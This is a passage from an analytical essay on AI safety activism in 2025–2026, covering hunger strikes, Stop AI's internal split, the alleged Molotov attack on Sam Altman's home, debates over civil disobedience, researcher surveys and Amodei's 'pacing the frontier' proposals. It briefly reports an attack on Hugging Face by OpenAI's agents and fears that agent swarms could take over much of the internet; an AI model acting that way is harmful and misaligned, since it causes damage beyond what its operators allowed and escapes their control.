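| April 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home | Violence | Plea of not guilty; no verdict by July |
| Autumn 2026 | Pull the Plug's interruptions of industry events | Disruption of private events | None |
| 19 November 2026 | Rally at Anthropic, then Stop AI's sit-in | Lawful protest, then civil disobedience | Four arrests at the sit-in |
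| From 23 November 2026 | Hunger strike at Anthropic | Lawful protest | None |

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 1 September 2025. Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days later, and The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) described three men taking part by mid-September. Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days.

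Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers and staff to stop their work immediately. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to do the same. He told Dazed that he had looked for a request Hassabis might meet within a couple of weeks. Business Insider and The Verge covered the hunger strikes, but according to UnHerd neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded.

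A hunger strike is legal and obstructs nobody, but many people would find it more extreme than a march. One outside Anthropic divided effective altruists. In the comments on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, one reader argued that the strike would get attention mainly from people who already agreed with it, and that others might then harm themselves to get the same attention. They reported the post to the forum's moderators. Another reader thought effective altruists were far too quick to decide that hunger strikes don't work, since nobody had strong evidence either way.

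The press coverage is evidence against the claim that only sympathisers would notice. The worry about imitation is better supported, since Trazzi said he was there in support of Reichstadter.

### Stop AI's break-up and the lockdown at OpenAI

Stop AI had been using civil disobedience for some time. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports that police arrested three of the group's protesters for trespassing after they allegedly refused to leave OpenAI's property. In November 2025, the group made national news when a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre.

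The same month, according to Goldman, the group's co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of its leaders, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Kirchner then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", and the company told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. No court has tested these allegations, and Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026.

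Stop AI says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. In early December, officers booked Reichstadter into the county jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

For anyone who wants to connect campaigners with violence, the lockdown is in one way better evidence than the firebombing, because Kirchner had helped found and lead the group. But if the reports are right, it also shows the group upholding its rule of nonviolence, since he fell out with his colleagues because they wanted to keep that rule.

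### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail landed on a metal gate outside Sam Altman's house and started a small fire. Less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. The federal complaint alleges that he hit the building's glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). Police found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a document on AI and "our impending extinction", in which he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". Nobody reported any injuries.

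San Francisco's district attorney charged the suspect with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, and with arson-related offences. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder* (2026) quotes the US attorney as saying he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

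Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best". She seems to dispute his intentions more than his actions, which she attributed to a mental health crisis rather than a wish to hurt people. She also said he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, she accuses prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to win a billionaire's support.

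On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants get treatment instead of standing trial. Ward said that the defence wasn't pursuing diversion for the moment and that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had convicted him of anything at that point.

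About a week before the firebombing, someone made an armed attack on the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a gunshot near Altman's property, though Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, says it was unclear whether they were aiming at him.

### Who blamed warnings of extinction

Three people with very different jobs connected the firebombing to talk of human extinction. Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, collects their words:

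- Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, spoke of the "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" held by "the Doomers". He said that putting such ideas out there has consequences.
- Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote: "This is the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'". He was slightly misquoting the title of the book that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares.
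- Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against alarm about AI, read some of the suspect's forum posts and saw "a long radicalization process shaped by 'AI existential risk' rhetoric".

Weiss-Blatt told Goldman in an interview that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence, and that the November lockdown had been a warning sign. She accepted that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but accused her of "raising the stakes about doom".

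These accusations are about a belief rather than a demand for a halt, so "doomers" could include many moderates, such as an evaluator who thinks AI might kill everyone but wants only better testing. The term could even include Altman, who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. His response to the attack was less sweeping than Lehane's. He called a recent New Yorker article about him "incendiary" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric, but he also said that fear and anxiety about AI were justified.

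One case isn't enough to establish whether warnings of extinction cause violence. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings suggest that he was probably thinking about extinction, and psychosis could have changed how he acted on the idea. Many people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, but the warnings could still push a few people towards violence. Even if they did, that would be a poor reason to call them false.

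### The replies

PauseAI said the suspect had no role in the organisation. He had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said none contained an explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". Goldman quotes a December 2025 post linked to the suspect that could also refer to peaceful campaigning: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

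Elmore said the server was public and global, and her American branch organised elsewhere. She thought people were smearing the group over a connection that barely existed.

According to Stop AI, Moreno-Gama joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone told him firmly that it would, and he posted nothing more.

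The Future of Life Institute condemned the attack the same day. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation "have no place" in the conversation about AI's future.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that groups seeking a pause or regulation are clearly different from people who want to destroy technology by force, though the two are easy to lump together. He recommended talking to the groups that want a pause or regulation. By his account, the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machines. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

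Wright similarly argues that if warnings of extinction helped to provoke the attack, seeing rich people block any political response to those warnings may have helped to provoke it too. His example is Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who gave $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future. Wright holds neither Brockman nor Yudkowsky morally responsible. His explanation is no better supported than Lehane's, but it fits the known facts about as well.

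### Did the blame hurt moderates?

The accusation is on record, but the reporting on the attack documents no damage to moderates. It records no fall in support for a reporting law among people who had heard about the attack, no legislator who dropped a bill because of it, and no cancelled meeting or withdrawn grant.

The polls Nolan cites predate the attack. In an NBC News poll in March, 26 per cent of voters had a positive view of AI and 46 per cent a negative one. Gallup found that the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22 to 31 per cent in a year. These polls can't show how the firebombing affected public opinion, though a public that already disliked AI may have been slow to turn against its critics.

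Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when news of the attack broke. She then had to divide her time between that work and questions about it. The distraction hurt PauseAI US, but Goldman reports no cancelled meetings.

Moderates did not appear to suffer a political disaster in the months after the firebombing. By early May the White House was considering compulsory clearance for some new models, and in November most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in close races lost. But Anthropic's Mythos model and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had given politicians strong new reasons to regulate AI, so moderates could have lost some support because of the firebombing and still come out ahead. A small loss would be almost impossible to detect without surveying the same people before and after 10 April.

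### Pull the Plug interrupts the industry

Pull the Plug, which asks only for citizens' assemblies, used more confrontational tactics than PauseAI in the autumn of 2026. In September, one of its members stood on a chair at a packed AI conference in London and told the audience that the men in charge of the technology were, at best, "completely incompetent". A clip of the protest got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post reported on it.

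Soon afterwards, three or four members planned to interrupt a technology industry dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Two unfurled a banner and shouted until people wrestled them out of the room, while a third, Emma, filmed. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes her as a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before. She had joined after the Hugging Face attack and a researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone, and said she wanted to show people that they weren't powerless.

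The group has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. Its interruptions drew attention, but Instagram likes don't show whether viewers came to prefer anyone more moderate. Viewers also might not know that the group formally demands assemblies, since the slogan at the dinner was "Pull the plug on Nvidia".

### The protests at Anthropic in November 2026

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.7 trillion. More than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters. The gathering began with a lawful rally against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a forecasting nonprofit.

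At noon, Stop AI's members sat down in front of the doors. Police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, took them to a police station and issued citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. People at both events told KTVU that they hoped the new Congress would find bipartisan support for some regulation, which is close to what moderates want.

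The coverage offers limited evidence on whether outsiders tell groups apart. KTVU described two rallies and said that "a second group" had blocked the entrance. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* did name Stop AI, but said that the demonstrations had "escalated" later in the day, which implied that the sit-in grew out of the rally. A hurried reader of the IBTimes article could easily think that Coxon and Kokotajlo had helped organise a blockade.

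David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that raises awareness of AI risk, wondered how much the protests would influence Anthropic's employees. He thought some had become too ready to accept the company's approach.

Four days later, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike at the same building. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he published eight conditions and promised to stop if any one was met. His demands included an end to recursive self-improvement and to all AI training. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that he also wanted Anthropic to spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

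Callender was open that he expected the strike to work through publicity, saying in Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* that it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if he had to go without food for more than 40 days. He planned to protest at OpenAI next. He also urged Californians to phone Governor Newsom and ask for a legislative session on RSI, which is ordinary lobbying. By 2 December he was on the tenth day of his strike.

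### How groups keep their distance

Campaign groups have used four main methods to separate themselves from people who break their rules.

Elmore expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI, and Stop AI later removed them too. Expelling people creates a clear record but doesn't stop them from protesting. One of them, Reichstadter, joined the March 2026 march to the AI companies' offices, as did members of PauseAI, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. In November he spoke through a megaphone at Stop AI's own sit-in and introduced himself as a co-founder, so few passers-by would have known that the group had removed him.

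The threat of a ban seems to have kept Moreno-Gama from discussing violence on Stop AI's forum. That protected the group's reputation, but it may also have meant that nobody there had a chance to talk him out of violence.

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all denounced the firebombing within days. In one experiment, moderates gained support when they distanced themselves from violent radicals, so the denunciations were probably sensible as well as right. But Lehane and Krishnan objected to the claim that AI may kill everyone, which a group that believes it can't disown, so condemning violence doesn't answer their criticism. Neither had accused the groups of approving of violence.

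PauseAI vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that the public won't associate it with extreme views. Joint marches and the similar names of PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race make that association harder to avoid.

It's less clear whether moderates did the same. The closest example is the Future of Life Institute, which supports audits and liability laws but also wrote the pause letter and funds PauseAI. The Associated Press and Fortune asked campaign groups for comment on the attack and quoted no evaluators or technical safety researchers. Moderates may have missed a chance to set themselves apart. Or reporters may not have seen them as part of the story, in which case speaking up could have led readers to connect them with it.

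### The argument over civil disobedience

On 2 December 2026, the local news site Mission Local asked whether the AI safety movement was ready for drastic measures. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, contrasted how urgent advocates say the danger is with how few of them are open to such measures. On this view, people who expect an apocalypse should be willing to do more than protest with signs.

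*The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had already defended escalation. In its account, researchers and campaigners raise the alarm, powerful companies ignore them, and campaigners move on to demonstrations and, if those fail too, to sit-ins, strikes, blockades or hacking for political ends. The post offers Ende Gelände, a German group that occupies coal mines, as a model. This describes how movements often develop, but it doesn't show that the later steps work. Hacking an AI company would also do much more lasting harm to moderates' reputations than a sit-in.

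In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab makes a more general case for variety. She thinks AI safety can learn from the climate movement, in which some groups try to change how the public thinks while others push for specific measures. Groups can specialise in this way without breaking the law, and PauseAI's branches could do so within their rules.

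Some opponents of drastic tactics share the fear of extinction but say that people who risk their health or lives for the cause have usually overestimated what they will achieve. High stakes make a successful protest more valuable, but they also make it more harmful to discredit the people trying to pass a law.

The two sides also disagree about whether peaceful lawbreaking prevents violence or leads to it. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, told Goldman after the firebombing that nonviolent organising mattered even more now, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt believes that such groups can radicalise their followers. The two known cases give Sizemore's claim little support. Kirchner already had nonviolent work to do when he allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff, and Moreno-Gama had found two peaceful groups before he allegedly went to Altman's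 house. But if a sit-in had persuaded someone not to commit an attack, newspapers would not have reported it.

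## How machine learning researchers, AI companies and funders have responded

Safety researchers and evaluators need other machine learning researchers to take their work seriously, AI companies to give them access to models, and funders to pay them. These insiders know far more about AI safety than most voters do, so they might find it easier to tell moderates from campaigners. But many of them would lose work or profits in a halt, so they have more reason to resent anyone who seems to want one.

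### How researchers received the 2023 letter

Leading researchers publicly disagreed about the Future of Life Institute's letter within days. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, signed it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said he disagreed with its premise and compared it to the Catholic Church calling for a moratorium on the printing press in 1440. In April, LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, held an online discussion to explain why they thought the pause was a bad idea.

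Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter. He thought only governments could make every team stop, and that it would be awful policy for them to pause a technology they didn't understand. He said rules on transparency and auditing would be more practical, and that the field should invest more in safety while it kept advancing. As the contrast effect predicts, a prominent opponent of the moratorium was presenting what moderates wanted as the sensible alternative.

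Ng may have held this view before he read the letter, though, and it did little to help moderates in the next major policy dispute, in 2024, when he and LeCun both opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required audits. Ng disliked many other parts of the bill, so he wasn't necessarily inconsistent. Still, praising audits as an alternative to a pause is easier than supporting a particular bill that requires them.

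The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, AI ethics researchers who co-wrote the paper, replied that the letter ignored harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks on AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data.

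These critics were happy to restrict AI companies but objected to talk of powerful future minds, which they thought made the companies' products sound more impressive than they were. An evaluator who warns about extinction but never asks for a pause could easily face the same objection.

Not all signatories shared the campaigners' views. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023) and found that many were less concerned about an AI apocalypse than about how fast companies were competing. These signatories signed to raise an alarm, so a signature is weak evidence that a researcher belonged to the radical flank.

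### Surveys of machine learning researchers

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023, about half a year after the letter, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked the researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

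| Preferred rate of progress | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| The current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Much faster | 15.6% |

About 35 per cent of respondents preferred slower progress and 38 per cent preferred faster progress. Hardly anyone chose "much slower", the answer closest to what PauseAI wants. But 70 per cent thought society should give AI safety research more priority.

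The answers about extinction depended on the wording. Researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, gave a median answer of 5 per cent. When the question was about the same outcome resulting from people being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is only one way of reaching the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered the two versions of the question, and many had probably never worked out a precise figure.

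Smaller surveys asked about related questions:

- For a 2025 report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics. Seventy per cent opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence until there was a way to fully control it.
- In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts. It found that 56 per cent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.
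- Severin Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), surveyed 111 AI experts. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is a basic idea in AI safety, that systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain power.

None of these surveys asked researchers what they thought of PauseAI, Stop AI or any other campaign. They separate the demand for a halt from safety research, but they don't separate opinions of campaigners from opinions of safety researchers. If the AAAI's respondents held the same views on safety research as Grace's, the overlap between the two majorities would be at least

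70 + 70 − 100 = 40 per cent.

On that assumption, at least four in ten researchers wanted more safety research but opposed a halt. Researchers can evidently reject the campaigners' demand without rejecting the moderates' work. But Field's result suggests that many AI experts know little about AI safety, and they may struggle to tell evaluators from activists.

In earlier surveys by Grace and her colleagues, the share of researchers who wanted safety research prioritised more was 49 per cent in 2016 and 69 per cent in 2022, so nearly all of the rise came before the letter. Support didn't collapse afterwards, as it might have if researchers had begun to associate safety work with people trying to stop their own research. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 also appeared between the last two surveys, and could have raised support enough to hide some damage from the letter. The comparison is also rough because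 the 2023 survey covered more conferences than the earlier ones.

### What safety experts said about pause campaigns

Evidence of what people think of the campaigners themselves comes mainly from a small set of interviews. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their movement had made. Three said that advocating a pause was bad, and one was in favour of a pause. Four said some people in the movement pushed views that were too extreme or weird. Their complaints included that Eliezer Yudkowsky was too sure of disaster and that PauseAI might put people off if it kept emphasising protest.

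Not all the experts wanted gentler language. David Krueger thought the movement was too scared to say things like "AI might take over", which he considered a good way to get attention and explain the danger. Evan Hubinger criticised Conjecture, an AI safety company, for attacking companies' safety policies because they didn't go far enough. Such attacks harm moderates more directly than being associated with people who make stricter demands, because here those people were arguing against a moderate measure.

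More of the experts had complaints unrelated to campaigns for a pause. Nine thought the movement relied too heavily on theoretical arguments, and eight thought it was too insular. Moderates could have lost the respect of other researchers for these reasons even without those campaigns.

The numbers are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. McLean chose people partly for variety and seniority and partly because he could reach them. He couldn't interview anyone from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised. All 17 interviewees already took the danger of extinction seriously. Their fear that PauseAI would put people off was a prediction about outsiders, which the surveys of outsiders didn't test. The interviews ended long before AI companies began to talk about slowing down.

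### Anthropic drops a pledge to pause

In September 2023, six months after the letter, Anthropic published a safety policy in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures failed to keep up with the models' abilities. This conditional pause was close to what many moderates wanted, and Anthropic could present it as more practical than an unconditional six-month pause.

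Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and removed the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under that rule, Anthropic is less likely to pause when companies are closely matched, which is when people worry most about them cutting corners.

Campaigners were stronger when Anthropic dropped the promise in 2026 than when it made it in 2023. PauseAI and Pull the Plug held their joint London march in the same month that Anthropic dropped it. If companies kept moderate commitments for fear of a halt, the campaigners' growing strength should have made Anthropic more reluctant to drop this one, but it seems to have feared its competitors more.

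### The staff letter of July 2026

Five months later, employees of the leading companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among those who signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

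Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry closely, reproduces the letter's full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The letter names no campaign group and doesn't mention the 2023 letter. Its stated reason is that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

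Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reprints, counted the signatures on the first evening and compared them with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

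The signatories were a small minority, but unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Dean Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 and warned safety advocates against looking "anti-AI", also signed. He now worked at OpenAI and said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down.

Mowshowitz thinks the letter succeeded in large part because the organisers asked only for preparation, avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and left the worst dangers vague. People could sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or merely possible. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

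That colleague also called it the first letter of its kind that they found "meaningfully reasonable". This is the closest any signatory came to describing a contrast effect, because viemccoy was comparing the new letter with earlier, presumably stricter ones. But the comment doesn't show whether those letters made this one more attractive or whether viemccoy would have signed it anyway.

Mowshowitz says some critics treated the letter as an alliance with "the anti-datacenter crowd", although it avoided the word "pause" and didn't ask anyone to stop building anything.

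Nate Soares of MIRI, by contrast, thought the letter played down the danger, though he called it decent "by the standards of 2024". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising how much it could improve the commute. Criticism like this may help the signatories with nervous officials, who can see that the strictest campaigners consider them too soft.

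### Amodei's essay and the reaction to it

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter and called for AI companies to slow down now. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
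3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and to find ways to verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had.

Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense back then", linking to the Future of Life Institute's letter. He argued that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers would have learned little from them during a pause. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Nora Belrose had made a similar argument in the 2023 debate. Amodei now thought the models were good enough to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

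Campaigners could reply that both researchers and governments needed the time. Governments might have used it to build the inspection methods and agreements that Amodei now wanted in a hurry.

Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei within hours and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, posted "Dario is right". *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in the Indian Express also lists Demis Hassabis as a supporter, but reports that others, including the investor David Sacks, questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

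Mark Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports his argument that companies already had good reasons to be careful, because they would be liable for serious harm and customers would prefer AI that did what they wanted. Meta had delayed its Muse agent to make it more secure. "We didn’t call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote in a post also quoted in *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026).

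But Zuckerberg also said that Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, and that other companies could do the same. Ng had responded similarly to the 2023 letter, rejecting the drastic proposal and recommending a milder one. This time the drastic proposal came from Amodei, the head of a rival company, so any attempt by Zuckerberg to look reasonable by comparison had little to do with protesters.

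Officials were also critical. Thomas reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that asked for exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's development.

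### Campaigners or the companies' own accidents?

Company leaders gave two main reasons for changing their minds, neither of which was a protest. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face and worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

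Altman told an interviewer that the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause was brief and affected only one company, but as far as the public record shows, three years of campaigning had not brought about a pause at any frontier developer.

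Companies have reason not to credit protesters, so their silence is only weak evidence that the protests had no influence. The timing also suggests that the incidents mattered more, because campaigners had been active since 2023 and the change came within weeks of the attack.

The staff letter fits this explanation less well. OpenAI admitted its agents' role on 21 July, and the letter came out a week later. Organisers would have struggled to write it and collect more than a thousand signatures in that time, so they had probably begun before the public knew who was responsible. In its endorsement, Anthropic pointed to research on self-improving AI that it had published in June. The attack may have attracted more signatures without having prompted the letter.

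Campaigners may have had more influence on the kind of promise companies were willing to make. In March 2026, Stop the AI Race demanded that each company promise to pause if all the others did. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a critic of the industry, describes Anthropic's June pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same. The pledge is very similar to the demand, but a company that wants to sound cautious without falling behind could easily think of such a condition by itself. Hassabis had also answered a question about a collective pause long before protesters gathered outside Anthropic.

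Protests may also influence AI companies through their employees. Protesters outside an office can reach staff directly, and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, later spoke at a rally against self-improving AI. Alberto credits his resignation with making worries about safety mainstream. Nobody has shown that protesters persuaded him or the people who signed the letter. Many of the signatories had worked on AI safety for years and already knew about the concerns.

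A survey could ask the signatories when they first came to favour preparing for a slowdown, what changed their minds, and whether campaigns for a pause made it easier or harder to say so at work. The last question matters most for moderates, because a researcher whose opinions were not influenced by PauseAI might still feel safer expressing them once "pause" had become the extreme position.

### When companies adopt part of the demand

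Politicians can dismiss protesters more easily than they can dismiss the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a halt starts to seem less outlandish when those executives call for a slower pace. This weakens the contrast between moderate proposals and calls for a halt, but it can still leave moderates better off.

In a hypothetical example, a legislator rates proposals from 0 (harmless) to 100 (outrageous). She first rates a halt 90 and a reporting law 30. After hearing from the companies, she rates the halt 70 and the law 15. The gap has shrunk from 60 points to 55, so the law benefits slightly less from comparison with the halt. But she is more likely to vote for the law because she finds it less objectionable than before.

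In 2023 the evaluators worried that companies would refuse to let them test models. Three years later Anthropic and OpenAI were offering them the same access as employees, so they no longer needed a radical group to make their request to test models sound modest.

Campaigners responded to Amodei's essay with larger demands. Five days after it appeared, protesters marched on OpenAI and Anthropic, calling for a treaty to limit what AI can do and a pause until stronger safeguards and international rules were in place. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* reports that they also urged employees to quit and asked the city to declare an AI emergency. Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race, which had earlier asked only for conditional promises, helped organise the protest. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced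 a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

Stricter demands restore the contrast, but the company may now get the benefit of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published more detailed proposals on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them:

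- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government power to block an unsafe model;
- evaluators inside each company;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop the next one;
- safety standards that a company must meet before it advances further.

In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A frontier developer was now presenting itself as the moderate choice between rivals who wanted fewer rules and politicians who wanted a ban. Legislators looking for a compromise could adopt his proposals, and independent groups that asked for more might then seem radical.

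Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agreed with many of Anthropic's proposals but told people to judge the company by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Two researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, feared that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

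Mowshowitz is less suspicious in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Independent moderates want the same things. As a test, Bullock suggested writing the strong bill Amodei described and seeing whether Anthropic supported it.

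Moderates also have a new job, which is checking companies' claims to be slowing down. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in October, in the prospectus for its share sale. It also argues that Anthropic can decide for itself which work counts as safety research under its new rule of waiting 14 days before using a frontier model to make better ones. Unlike protesters, outside evaluators with enough access could check such claims.

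### Money for safety research

Haines judged moderate civil rights groups by how much outside money they received. To apply his method to AI, a researcher would rank safety organisations from most moderate to most radical and collect their annual income, leaving out what companies spend on their own staff. Nobody appears to have published a consistent series of these figures. Announcements of new programmes give a rougher picture.

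| Year | Programme | Source of money | Amount announced | Planned before the March 2023 letter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's first safety grants | Philanthropy, mainly Elon Musk | About $7 million | Yes |
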